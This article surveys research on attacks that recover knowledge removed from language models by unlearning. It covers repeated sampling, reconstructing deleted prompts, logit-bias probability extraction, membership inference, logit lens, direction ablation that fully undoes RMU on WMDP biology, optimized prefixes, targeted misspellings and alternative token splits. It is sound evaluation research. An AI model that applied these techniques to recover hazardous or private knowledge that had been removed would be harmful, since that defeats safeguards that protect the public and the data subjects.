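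The paper's most striking figure, an increase of 1,750%, comes from the second row. The new score, 17.8%, is still below what guessing would achieve, but dividing the accuracy on all questions by the accuracy on answered ones shows that the model went from answering about 2% of the questions to about 38%. When it did answer, it was right 46.8% of the time, compared with 46.6% for the original model. The removal had mostly stopped the model from answering, and a translation into Farsi partly reversed that.

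The case against RMU is weaker. With the Hindi prompts, Zephyr answered about nine in ten biology questions but got only 32.1% of those right, or about 9% after correcting for guessing. The original model scored 66.3%. Doshi and Stickland confirmed with a statistical test that the models' answers weren't random, but picking the best of many prompts tends to inflate a score, and these prompts recovered only a small part of the original model's knowledge.

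### Asking the same question many times

All these tests change the question, but an attacker can also keep the question and collect more replies. If each reply contains the deleted answer with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent replies contains it is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each sampled reply has a $p = 1\%$ chance of containing the answer, an attacker who independently samples $k = 100$ replies has a $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, chance of seeing it at least once. A tester who used greedy decoding would see a single reply, almost certainly without the answer, and might record the fact as removed.

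In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) drew 200 replies to each TOFU question about 20 authors whose details were meant to be removed from the model. They then calculated how often at least one of $k$ replies would be correct.

| Model | 1 reply | 16 replies | 128 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| After NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| Retrained without the deleted authors | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |
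| After RULE, their own method | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

NPO's score rose from 20.6% with one reply to 74.5% with 128, but most of those right answers must be guesses or inferences, because the retrained model, which had never seen the deleted authors, rose from 16.9% to 62.2%. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) also reports correct answers from a retrained model and suggests that the deleted authors resemble the remaining ones. With the retrained model's score as the chance rate, the earlier correction gives the share of answers that NPO left behind as about 4% for one reply and 33% for 128. Repeated sampling therefore exposes knowledge that a single reply misses, but much less than the raw scores suggest.

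The risk also varies between questions. If every question had a 20.6% chance of leaking per reply, practically all of them would leak within 128 replies, yet a quarter did not. Some answers come up often and others almost never, so a developer can't use the average for one reply to predict what will happen over a hundred.

RULE samples replies during the removal, adds the ones that leak to the forget set, and trains against them too. Its 4.1% is excellent if the goal is to keep the answers out of the text. But a model that never learned the facts would score far higher by luck, so the result doesn't show that the altered model has become like one.

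Qian and colleagues combined sampling with their multi-step questions. Among questions where NPO had seemed to work on Llama-3.1-8B, sampling recovered the answers to 49% of the direct ones and 59% of the multi-step ones. The multi-step rate was higher in 14 of their 18 combinations of model and method. Lucky guesses may also explain part of this gap, since there are far fewer continents than countries to guess from.

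Decoding settings can determine whether repeating a query helps an attacker. On TOFU, leakage barely changed with more replies at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.2, but it rose with more replies at a temperature of 0.2 and a top-p of 1.0. A low top-p excludes the first token of the deleted answer unless that token is already among the most probable. Reisizadeh and colleagues observe that when the token is sampled, the rest of the answer tends to follow with high confidence. A service that fixes top-p at a low value could therefore prevent much of this leakage, but its replies would be more repetitive.

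What can a developer conclude after drawing many replies and finding no leak? Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, give an upper bound on the chance that the next reply leaks. When none of $n$ replies has leaked, their bound at 95% confidence reduces to

$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 100 clean replies the bound is about 3%, and for 1,024 it is about 0.3%. Even at 0.3%, an attacker who could draw 1,000 further replies would have about a 95% chance of success. To show that an attacker with 100 replies succeeds less than 1% of the time, a developer would need about 30,000 clean replies to that one question. Scholten and colleagues acknowledge that the bound covers only the exact prompt tested.

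They applied it to a Llama 2 model from which other researchers had removed knowledge of Harry Potter. Under greedy decoding the knowledge appeared to be gone, but for 38% of the questions the upper bound on the leak rate was above 10%. The true rates may be lower.

One proposed remedy for leakage trains the model to give nearly the same reply every time it is asked a forget-set question. This reduced leakage in the tests run by the paper that proposed it, but in the *Leak@k* comparison a version of it leaked 76.4% over 128 replies, slightly more than plain NPO.

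### Finding out what the developer removed

So far the attacker has known what to ask. In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption and tried to reconstruct the deleted questions. A question can be sensitive even if nobody gets the answer. In one of their examples, a developer trains a clinical assistant to suppress the link between a patient and HIV treatment. If the assistant refuses oddly whenever a question mentions both, the refusal reveals the link.

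The tests covered three removal methods, NPO, direct preference optimization (DPO) and LUNAR, on three models with seven or eight billion parameters. DPO trains the model to prefer a refusal to the original answer, and LUNAR redirects the model's activations towards those it has when it doesn't know something. The attacker sees only text and has neither the old model nor the forget set, but does have a collection of prompts that the developer did not target for removal. The attack combines names and question patterns from these prompts, measures how much each reply resembles a refusal, and uses more of its queries on the combinations that look most suspicious.

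In the main tests, the developer had removed private facts about one person or thing, or about one pair in the PISTOL benchmark, which covers relationships. The attack always identified the right target.

| Benchmark | Query limit | Deleted questions recovered | Reconstructed questions that were really deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUSK | 500 | 86% | 68% |
| PISTOL | 1,000 | 95% | 66% |
| TOFU | 5,000 | 87% | 58% |

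Averaged over the benchmarks, the attack recovered 97% of the deleted questions after DPO, 94% after NPO and 78% after LUNAR. LUNAR's refusals were narrower, so the attacker missed more questions but had fewer false positives. With LUNAR, 80% of the reconstructed questions were correct, compared with 59% for DPO and 53% for NPO.

On PISTOL, Au and colleagues still recovered the answers to 96% of the questions from the NPO models, even though the models' replies had no words in common with the true answers.

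Their claim to need up to 99.7% fewer queries than exhaustive search is less impressive than it sounds because, for TOFU, it assumes that exhaustive search tries 223 names in all 3,606 question wordings, about 804,000 queries. They had already condensed those wordings into 74 patterns and kept 30. Trying every name with 30 patterns would take 6,690 queries, not many more than their limit of 5,000. However, when the attack had to search the full set of wordings, it also found the right person every time on both Llama models, but only half the time on the third model, Gemma.

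The bigger limitation is the attacker's prior knowledge. The target's name has to appear in the prompts that the developer kept. This is plausible for someone with a public career and one private fact, but less so for a private individual whose every mention the developer has removed. When two people were removed at once, the attack still ranked both above everyone else, but it sometimes misjudged how many people had been removed.

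Au and colleagues doubt that more refusals or more varied refusals would solve the problem. They suggest that an outsider should be unable to tell from the replies which questions concern deleted information. A model that refuses only when asked about one patient fails this test even if it never reveals a diagnosis.

### What the replies can establish

One recovery is enough to refute a claim of removal, provided the answer is hard to guess. Reisizadeh and colleagues asked for the new number of a Polish bus route that used to be 666. After NPO, the model produced the correct answer, 669, within 64 replies, but so did the model retrained without the article, so this recovery is weak evidence against removal. A deleted paragraph reproduced word for word would be much stronger evidence.

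The tester also has to recognize when an answer contains the removed knowledge. Qian and colleagues point out that common word-matching scores reject "soccer" when the reference answer is "association football". *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) finds the same problem on a larger scale. In its tests, many facts seem nearly inaccessible under exact matching but show up clearly when the score measures meaning.

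Failing to elicit knowledge with many prompts does not confirm its removal, because other prompts might succeed and a refusal can hide intact knowledge. A filter that deletes "Ottawa" from every reply would also look like removal. A model may also reveal nothing because it is broken. After NPO on WMDP's biology questions, Reisizadeh and colleagues found no leakage however many free-form replies they sampled, but the replies were gibberish.

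Telling whether a model has lost information or only refuses to reveal it requires more than text-only access. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses token scores to show that a model trained to refuse had kept the private information and had only become more likely to answer "I don't know".

For some harms, it may not matter whether the knowledge remains in the weights. If a stranger asks a chatbot for someone's home address, the harm depends on whether the address appears in a reply. *Leak@k* takes this view and counts removal as successful if even the worst of $k$ replies leaks nothing. A filter could meet that standard as well as a change to the weights could.

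This standard is sensible when the attacker can get only text and $k$ is at least as large as the number of replies the attacker can collect. The developer must still worry about prompts that nobody has tried. The standard also needs a broad definition of a leak, because a reply that contains no medical information can still harm the patient in Au and colleagues' example.

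## Access to output probabilities

An attacker with access to output probabilities sees the model's replies and how probable each candidate for the next token was. The replies contain only the tokens that the service picked, but a deleted answer may still appear among the other candidates, for example in second or tenth place.

Suppose a developer removes the capital of Canada from a toy model with a vocabulary of five tokens. These are its probabilities for the token after "The capital of Canada is":

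| Next token | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | 90% | 6% |
| Toronto | 4% | 2% |
| Montreal | 3% | 1% |
| Vancouver | 2% | 1% |
| unknown | 1% | 90% |

If the service always picks the most probable token, an attacker who sees only the text gets "unknown" every time. An attacker who also sees the probabilities can learn from one query that "Ottawa" ranks second, with 60% of the probability not assigned to "unknown".

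If the service samples its replies, an attacker who sees only text can estimate the probabilities by repeating the query. At a temperature of 1, "Ottawa" would appear in about one in 17 replies, although the attacker might need 200 replies to be fairly sure that it is more common than "Toronto". If the removal had lowered the probability of "Ottawa" to 0.01%, the attacker would need about 10,000 replies to see it once. An attacker who can see probabilities would still need only one query, as long as the service reports tokens that far down the list.

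Longer answers work similarly, because the rest of the answer tends to follow once the first token is in place, as Reisizadeh and colleagues observed. If the service lets users write the start of the reply, an attacker who sees that token in the list of candidates can supply it instead of waiting for the service to pick it.

Finding Ottawa in second place doesn't prove that the model was ever taught the answer, since a model that had only seen the names of some Canadian cities in training might rank it there too. This test therefore also needs the chance baseline described earlier. Some tests score only the answer's rank because, as *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, raw probabilities vary so much between tokens that they make scores unstable.

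### Multiple-choice scores are probability scores

Many tests that assume a "black-box" attacker need access to output probabilities. WMDP's usual score depends on the logits of the four option letters, and TOFU's truth ratio depends on the probabilities of whole answers, neither of which a chatbot's user can see. A developer who reports a low WMDP score has therefore tested more than text-only access, but the test is narrow. The score depends only on which letter has the highest logit, so a correct answer ranked a close second counts the same as one ranked last.

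Jang and colleagues compared the letter score with the model's written answers. They used WMDP's biology questions to test eight removal methods on models from the Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3 families. They adapted Doshi and Stickland's rewordings, translations and worked examples, and put irrelevant English, Latin or Hindi text before some questions.

The Hindi text had by far the largest effect, and only on a method called ELM (Erasure of Language Memory). The original Zephyr model scored 66.5% and the ELM version about 30%. With Hindi filler in front of the question, the ELM version scored 57.3%. After correction for guessing, a few words of irrelevant Hindi raised the ELM version's score from about 7% to 43%, more than three quarters of the original model's 55%.

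None of the other seven methods showed a comparable recovery under the prompts. Three of them, including RMU, also kept most of the models' general abilities. The other four lowered scores on general questions, so part of their apparent success may come from damage to the models overall.

The letter score and the written answers mostly agreed, and Jang and colleagues conclude that logits are not meaningfully more informative than output. This conclusion is fair for this test, and it means someone with text-only access could have carried out the Hindi attack. But we can infer little from it about attackers who use the rest of the probability distribution, because the letter score discards that information.

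### Scoring by letter and by text

The verdict can change completely with the scoring rule, as Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found when they scored the same models in several ways. Scoring by letter shows the model the question $q$ with its four options and takes

$$\hat{\ell} = \arg\max_{\ell \in \{A,B,C,D\}} \Pr(\ell \mid q, \text{options})$$

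Scoring by text shows it only the question and asks which of the four answers it would be most likely to write:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \; \frac{1}{|a|} \log \Pr(a \mid q)$$

Dividing by the number of tokens, $|a|$, keeps short answers from scoring higher just because they are short. For the capital of Canada, the first rule tests whether the model can pick "Ottawa" from a list, and the second tests whether "Ottawa" scores higher than "Toronto" when the model is not shown a list. A tester can also let the model generate text freely and check the output.

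Enhanced GCG is an attack that uses the weights to search for a string of 100 tokens to put before every question. Under this attack, the altered model got 53.9% of the WMDP biology questions right when scored by letter, not far from the original model. When scored on its written answers, it got 26.3%, little better than without the attack. Further training on other data also restored the letter score, but the score for written answers recovered much less, particularly after NPO.

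Another experiment searched for the shortest string that would make the model answer correctly when added to a question. A short string suggests that the knowledge is easy to elicit. The experiment compared the original Zephyr with its RMU and NPO versions on 100 questions from each WMDP subject.

| What counted as a correct answer | After RMU | After NPO |
|---|---|---|
| The right letter is the most probable of the four | Slightly fewer successes than the original | Slightly fewer |
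| The right letter is the most probable token in the whole vocabulary | Far fewer | Far fewer |
| The model writes out the right answer | Fewer on biology and cybersecurity | Often more |

A developer could report that NPO barely works, works well or makes things worse, depending on which row they pick. Removal shouldn't teach a model biology, so the last result more likely means that NPO made the model easier to steer with an optimized string.

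Multiple-choice answers also contain very little information, so a long optimized prompt may be supplying the answers itself, as Feng and colleagues suggest. Choosing one option out of four takes two bits, so the answers to 55% of about 1,300 questions take roughly 1,430 bits. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits, enough in principle for all of these answers. But the attackers optimized the string on fewer than ten questions, and it's hard to see where it would have got the answers to the rest.

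Their other warning is more convincing. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each of TOFU's 200 invented authors and trained Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU, on some of the questions. The model then did significantly better on questions about authors who were not in its training data. The answer options must follow patterns that a model can learn, so a score above the 25% expected from guessing does not prove that the model had knowledge of the authors.

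The right rule depends on the attacker. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* argues that comparing options is uninformative when the model gives all of them a low probability, because none of them resembles what it would write. That is a good objection if the attacker wants a chatbot to write out a protocol. But if the attacker already has a shortlist and can read probabilities, a model that reliably gives the right option the highest probability leaks information, even if all four answer letters together have a probability of 1%.

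### Testing whether a text was deleted

The attacks described so far try to get an answer from the model. In membership inference, the attacker already has a text and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. After a removal, the attacker instead tries to determine whether the text was in the forget set or was never in the training data.

The simplest method is to measure the probability the model assigns to the text. However, *OLMo-Detect* (2026) points out that a text can be probable either because the model memorized it or because it is predictable. One remedy is to compare the score with that of a smaller model from the same family, which will have memorized less. Another is Min-K% Prob, which *KUDA* (2026) uses to test removal. It averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens, on the theory that unseen text usually contains a few tokens the model rates as very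 unlikely. Removal by gradient ascent can push these scores to abnormal values, which also reveals the deletion.

A stronger method asks what score to expect for this particular text in each of the two cases. The attacker trains many private copies, or shadow models. Some learn the text $z$ and then go through the removal procedure with $z$ in the forget set. Others never see $z$ and go through the same procedure with other texts. The attacker then queries the real model, obtains a score $s$ for $z$ (such as its loss, which is high when the text is improbable), and computes

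$$\Lambda(z) = \frac{p(s \mid \text{learned } z, \text{ then removed it})}{p(s \mid \text{never saw } z)}$$

If a score like $s$ is six times as common among the first group of shadow models as among the second, then $\Lambda = 6$, which is evidence that the developer deleted $z$.

*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* introduces RULI, a framework that includes a privacy test. The attacker in this test knows the training and removal algorithms, has data similar to the training data, and may choose which texts to target, but can query only the final model. The paper calls this black-box access, but the attack needs a loss or a confidence score, which text alone doesn't provide.

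In the text experiments, the researchers trained two small models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-70m, on 15,000 records that included particular seven-token sequences, and then removed some of these sequences. With 60 shadow models, RULI detected up to 54% of the sequences removed by gradient ascent, while wrongly flagging 1% of those the model had never seen. For 250 removed and 250 unseen sequences, that is up to about 135 correct detections and two or three false alarms.

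A real attacker would seldom have a set of candidate texts where half had been deleted. If one in 1,000 had been deleted, the same test would produce about 19 false alarms for every correct detection. The test would still be useful to someone who already had strong grounds to suspect that a particular text had been deleted.

Some records are also much easier to detect than others. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, RULI caught 7% of randomly chosen images at the same false-alarm rate after they were deleted with a form of gradient ascent. It caught about 23% when the targets were images that the original model had memorized unusually well and the forget set also contained ordinary images. A developer who looks only at the average over random records could therefore underestimate the risk to the people whose records are easiest to detect.

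Much of RULI's advantage seems to come from this choice of targets. When images were removed with a method called Scrub, an earlier likelihood-ratio test, U-LiRA, detected 1.1% of them at a 1% false-alarm rate, about what guessing would achieve. Testing U-LiRA on the more vulnerable targets raised the detection rate to 8.6%, and switching to RULI's own test raised it to 11.8%.

RULI includes a second test, for auditors, which measures whether the altered model treats a deleted text as a retrained model would. The results of the two tests can differ sharply. At a 1% false alarm rate, after a method that prunes small weights, the privacy test detected only 1.4% of deleted images, but the audit test distinguished 23.3% of them from images in a retrained model. An outsider could hardly identify the deleted images, even though the method imitated retraining poorly.

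It's unclear how well these methods work on large models. Almost no one has the resources to train dozens of shadow copies of a frontier model, and the paper says that testing individual texts this way may be impractical at scale. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) adds that membership tests have performed poorly on large language models because texts inside and outside the training data share so many phrases. It suggests reducing the compute needed by training only a small set of added weights for each shadow model.

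### Knowing that something was deleted

An attacker who runs a successful membership test learns that the developer deleted a text, but nothing new about what it said, because the attacker had to supply the text. In the Canada example, the attacker instead reads the answer, "Ottawa", off the list without learning whether anybody tried to remove it.

An attacker who can test whether a model was trained on a given text can also use the test to recover a missing detail, if that detail has few possible values. Suppose the attacker knows the wording of a medical record except for the diagnosis, and only five diagnoses are plausible. The attacker can test all five versions of the record and see whether one stands out. This method would fail for a missing seven-digit phone number, because a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 100,000 of the ten million versions.

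An attacker can sometimes tell that something was deleted without seeing probabilities. In *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026), the attacker sees only text and compares replies to deleted questions with replies to similar questions about made-up authors. One signal comes from a separate model that judges whether a reply amounts to "The speaker does not know." After DPO, which trains a model to prefer refusals, this signal ranked a deleted question above one about a made-up author 61% of the time for a model with one billion parameters and 88% for one with eight billion, compared with 50% for guessing. Bigger models leaked more, perhaps because they learned more precisely what to refuse.

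More detailed output still helps the attacker. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) found that one attack, which compares the model before and after the removal, worked better as the attacker went from seeing only the top label to seeing every probability.

### What commercial services show

The main commercial services show customers much less than these tests assume. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, does not support log probabilities, the form in which services usually report token probabilities. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers report that several models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 returned them with reasoning turned off. Customers could also request them for up to 20 alternative tokens, but some of these requests ended in server errors.

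Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* documents how to use Claude with software written for OpenAI's models. It states that requests for log probabilities are ignored and that the corresponding field in the response is always empty.

Google used to offer output probabilities for Gemini models, and its *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* showed customers how to print the chosen token and its alternatives. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked why this no longer worked and was told that Gemini 3 models no longer return log probabilities, by design. The feature still worked for J_Kvt on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a user in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported that it had stopped working on 2.5 as well.

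Such restrictions exist partly because probabilities can reveal some of a model's weights. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses the model's last step, which multiplies a list of $h$ activations by a matrix to produce a logit for every token. There may be 100,000 tokens but only a few thousand activations, so the logits can vary in only $h$ independent ways. An attacker who collects more than $h$ complete sets of logits can work out $h$, and then the matrix up to a linear transformation. This cost less than $20 for two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage.

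No service they knew of returned complete sets of logits. OpenAI's returned the top five log probabilities, but it also let customers add a bias $B$ to the logit of any token they chose. A large enough bias lifts an obscure token $i$ into the top five, and comparing it there with an ordinary leading token $R$ gives the original difference between their logits:

$$v_R - v_i = \log p_R - \log p_i + B$$

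This matters for knowledge removal because a customer could use the same query to look up a deleted answer ranked 40,000th. With logit bias, a service that returned only the top five probabilities in effect gave access to the whole distribution. Carlini and colleagues could also recover logits from a service that returned no probabilities, by adjusting the biases until the chosen token changed, at about ten times the cost. An attacker can therefore still get more than text from a service that hides probabilities but accepts logit bias. Anthropic's compatibility layer ignores logit bias as well.

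OpenAI and Google both changed their services in response to this research, but the research can't explain every restriction. Earlier, in 2023, OpenAI stopped customers from combining log probabilities with an option that repeated the prompt. The combination had returned a probability for every token of a text the customer submitted, which is what a membership test needs. According to a user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, OpenAI's reasoning models have never offered log probabilities. Neither the changelog entry for GPT-6 Astra nor the reply on Google's forum gives a reason.

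An outside customer therefore can't run RULI's test or compute a standard WMDP score on these newest models, but the developer can. The customer can still estimate some probabilities by counting replies. Recent Claude models reject any temperature below 1 and any top-p other than 0.99, so their replies are nearly unfiltered samples. If the model in the Canada example ran with those settings, "Ottawa" would appear about 60 times in 1,000 replies. An answer with a probability of 0.01% would probably never appear, because a top-p of 0.99 excludes the least likely tokens.

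## Access to weights and activations

An attacker who has a model's weights can run it on their own computer, where no service hides probabilities or filters replies. They can also do three things that would be impossible with any amount of output alone.

Attackers with this access can read the activations at every layer while the model processes a prompt such as "The capital of Canada is". They can also compute gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an activation, a weight or part of the input changed slightly. They can alter the activations during a run, for example by pausing after layer 7, editing the numbers and then running the remaining layers. And they can change the weights by training the model further or setting some weights to zero.

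Anyone who downloads the weights has all three powers. A developer might grant an outside auditor only the power to read, but reading alone recovered the least knowledge in the most complete comparison of these attacks.

Some removal methods fail even when the attacker uses none of these powers. A developer can leave the weights unchanged and add a system prompt that forbids the topic, or change how the software picks tokens. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* points out that anyone running the model themselves can delete the prompt or go back to ordinary decoding, and the original model will answer. Removal by fine-tuning is much harder to judge, because the fact may be gone from the new weights or still encoded in them.

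### Reading a middle layer

Each layer of a language model adds its result to a running total, so the activations halfway through have roughly the same format as those at the end. The logit lens takes advantage of this. It applies $W$, the matrix that turns the model's last activations into logits, to the activations $h^{(\ell)}$ after an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$v^{(\ell)} = W h^{(\ell)}$$

The attacker runs the prompt once, saves the activations at each layer, multiplies each set by $W$ and looks at the tokens with the highest scores. If "Ottawa" leads at layer 20 and "unknown" leads at the last layer, the model computed the answer and then replaced it. Patil and colleagues' Head Projection attack collects its candidate answers this way.

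The lens needs no training and no deleted data. But because $W$ is fixed, the lens will miss any information that the removal has moved into a form $W$ doesn't pick up.

How well the lens works should therefore depend on where in the model a removal acts. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* compared a model's activations before and after removal and found that they barely changed in the first two thirds of the layers, then diverged sharply. A removal like that leaves many layers that an attacker can read with the lens. RMU, by contrast, retrains layers 5 to 7 of a 32-layer model, and its effects carry through to all the later layers.

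### Removing a direction

A list of activations can be treated as a vector with thousands of dimensions. If the removal taught the model to add roughly the same vector to its activations whenever a prompt touches on the forbidden subject, an attacker who can work out that vector's direction can subtract it during a run, leaving the rest of the activations unchanged.

The difference-in-means method finds the direction by averaging. The attacker runs the same prompts through the models from before and after the removal, takes the mean activations of each at a given layer, and subtracts one from the other. If $r$ is the resulting direction, scaled to length 1, the attacker then replaces each set of activations $h$ with

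$$h' = h - (h \cdot r)\, r$$

If $h = (3, 4)$ and $r = (0, 1)$, removing the component of $h$ along $r$ gives $(3, 0)$ and leaves the other component unchanged.

RMU is an obvious target for this, since it trains the model to push its activations towards one fixed random vector. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, describe the effect as flooding the model with noise that obscures its access to the knowledge. They also prove that a random direction in a large space is almost perpendicular to any given concept's direction. With 4,096 dimensions, as in Zephyr-7B, their bound puts the chance of an overlap above 0.1 at less than one in 300 million. Subtracting the noise should therefore cost the model very little. (The proof assumes that every direction is equally likely. RMU's vector has only positive entries, so the bound doesn't strictly cover it.)

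### Five attacks on the same models

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues tried these methods and several others on three altered versions of Zephyr-7B. One was the public RMU model, and they trained the other two themselves, one with NPO and one with DPO. The DPO model, which learned to refuse questions about the hazardous subject, served as a comparison with ordinary safety training. The scores are for the biology questions in WMDP, where guessing gets 25% and the original model got 64.4%.

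| Attack | What the attacker changes or reads | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Logit lens, best layer | Reads activations | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Optimized prefix | Changes the prompt | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Direction removal | Alters activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Deleting selected weights | Changes weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
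| Training on five forget-set examples | Changes weights | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |

(The paper gives the DPO model's logit-lens score as 56% in its text but 48.2% in its table of results.)

Direction removal completely undid RMU. After correction for guessing, the share of questions the model could answer rose from about 7% to 53%, the same as in the original model. The attack is unlikely to have supplied the answers itself, because it subtracts only one direction per layer, averaged over many prompts, and the test has 1,273 questions.

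The same reasoning applies to training on five examples, because five examples cannot teach a whole field. Łucki and colleagues also trained the models on ten examples from general biology, chosen to exclude the hazardous material, and the scores rose to 61.6% for RMU, 57.0% for DPO and 52.7% for NPO. Larger training sets raised the scores further.

Researchers looked for weights that mattered on hazardous text but not on general questions. These made up 0.9% of the RMU model, 2.0% of the NPO model and 2.4% of the DPO model. Unexpectedly, setting them to zero made all three models show more hazardous knowledge. The likely explanation is that the removal had built a small mechanism that blocked the knowledge, and deleting those weights broke it.

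Łucki and colleagues conclude that removal methods mostly hide knowledge, as safety training does. Their results support a harsher conclusion about RMU, that it protected the knowledge less well than plain refusal training with DPO against anyone who could do more than read activations. The RMU model scored higher than the DPO model under every attack except the logit lens. However, DPO reduced performance more on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where the original model scored 58.1%, the RMU model 57.1% and the DPO model 49.7%.

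NPO resisted the attacks best overall, and the paper reports signs of deeper removal. Damage to the model alone probably doesn't explain this resistance. The NPO model's MMLU score fell to 52.1%, but the DPO model lost more general knowledge and still leaked more under every attack.

Results on WMDP's cybersecurity questions were less clear, partly because the original model scored only 42.6%, which left less to recover. Direction removal raised the RMU model's score from 27.7% to 41.6%. Applying it to every layer of the NPO model damaged the model so badly that its MMLU score fell to about chance.

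### Why reading can recover less than prompting

The logit lens requires access to activations, while using the optimized prefix requires only the ability to enter text. Yet the prefix recovered more knowledge from all three models, and far more from the RMU model (53.9% against 31.8%). The 31.8% also slightly overstates the lens's performance, because it is the best result from many layers and the RMU model scored 29.9% with no attack.

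Passing a test limited to reading a model's layers, as Patil and colleagues' Max-Entropy defence did, is almost no evidence that a defence will withstand an attacker who has the weights. Such an attacker can also add the prefix to the prompt or subtract a direction from the model's activations.

### Finding an attack and applying it

Łucki and colleagues used the weights to search for the prefix, scoring each candidate by how closely the altered model's activations matched the original model's. They optimized it on only six questions, and it then worked across the whole test. Very few people could have found the prefix, but someone with far less access could copy it from a website and type it in.

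That person may gain less than the 53.9% suggests. It is a score for choosing the letter of the right answer, and in Feng and colleagues' tests this kind of attack helped little when the model had to write out its answer. Łucki and colleagues easily found prefixes that made the RMU model produce fluent text about the subject, but its answers were often wrong, and the prefixes that scored best did not always make it coherent.

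A second attack depends even more clearly on access to activations. Particular words trigger noise in an RMU model's activations. In one question, the noise began at the first token of "virulence" and stayed in every token after it. Inserting stray characters into the questions at regular intervals hardly changed the score. But when the researchers used the activations to find where the noise began, and altered the spelling only there, the RMU model scored within 2.2 points of the original model on the same altered questions. These questions are ordinary text, and although the researchers prepared them with Zephyr's activations, they also raised the accuracy of a different RMU model, based on Mixtral-8x7B, by up to 29%.

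| Attack | Access used to find it | Access needed to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None beyond applying it | Reading activations |
| Direction removal | Reading activations, by default in both versions | Altering activations |
| Optimized prefix | Weights of both versions | Text |
| Targeted misspelling | Reading activations, by default in both versions | Text |

Keeping the weights secret therefore protects a model from the search, but not from strings found on a similar model. A test that assumes a chatbot's users invent all their own prompts will underestimate what they can do. RMU's designers had in mind an attacker without the weights, and such an attacker can also use these two attacks.

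### When the attacker lacks the original model

Łucki and colleagues used activations from the original model for the direction removal in the table. An attacker who had that model could get the knowledge by asking it, so the 64.7% is best read as a measure of how much of that knowledge RMU left in the weights.

They also tested a version for an attacker who has only the altered model. This attacker compares hazardous questions with harmless text in that one model, instead of comparing two models on the same prompts. The table shows the biology scores for two sources of harmless text.

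| Where the comparison activations came from | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original model | 64.9% | 45.7% | 56.1% |
| The altered model, on Wikipedia text | 52.5% | 49.4% | 47.8% |
| The altered model, on general exam questions | 54.6% | 42.2% | 56.1% |

(The scores in the top row differ slightly from those in the main comparison, and for DPO by more than five points. The paper doesn't explain why.)

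Without using the original model, the attack on RMU recovered 70% to 75% of that model's knowledge, after correction for guessing. It also did a little more harm, lowering the MMLU score to about 53%. The harm makes sense because the difference between hazardous questions and harmless text includes the subject matter as well as the noise, so subtracting it removes some of both. For NPO, the Wikipedia version did better than the one that used the original model.

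This attacker can also skip directions altogether. Training on a few examples needs only the new weights, and it took RMU to 62.4%.

### Unusual token splits

Someone who runs the model also controls how its input is formatted. A chatbot service wraps each message in hidden formatting, and a model can learn to withhold knowledge only when that formatting is present. Łucki and colleagues found this in one of their early DPO models, which scored 28.7% on the biology questions with the chat formatting and 46.8% without it. They fixed the problem by using the formatting in only half of the training examples.

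The attacker also controls how text is split into tokens. Ordinary software always splits a given text the same way, but the vocabulary usually allows many other splits. For example, "Canada" might normally be one token, but it can also be written as "Can" and "ada". *The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026) introduces an attack called Toketive that uses these alternative splits. Its attacker has the released model but not the earlier version or the deleted data, and does not know which removal method the developer used.

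Toketive tries different ways of splitting a question into tokens and reads the activations for the question's subject about a third of the way through the layers. If these nearly match the activations from the normal split, the change to the model will probably still take effect. If they are very different, the model may no longer recognize the question, so the attack keeps splits that fall in between. It discards replies that contain the new answer and takes the most common remaining reply as its guess at the old answer.

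Baser and colleagues tested six methods for changing facts on five models with eight or thirteen billion parameters. On average, 38.6% of randomly chosen alternative splits produced the old answer. The rate ranged from about 20% to 59% across combinations of model, method and dataset.

These rates understate how often the right answer survives the edit, because unusual splits also cause errors in an unedited model. In one test on Llama 3, 70.1% of the splits gave the right answer before the edit and 43.8% still gave it afterwards, so the edit changed the answer for fewer than half of the splits that had worked.

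When Toketive used activations to choose the splits, the old answer ranked first for 60.9% of the facts and in the top five for 74.5% (AttackSuccess@5). With random splits, the top-five rate was only 36.9%. But an attacker can do fairly well without looking inside the model. Choosing splits by how much their tokens differed from the normal ones gave an average top-five rate of about 58%, so much of the attack's success comes from controlling the tokens.

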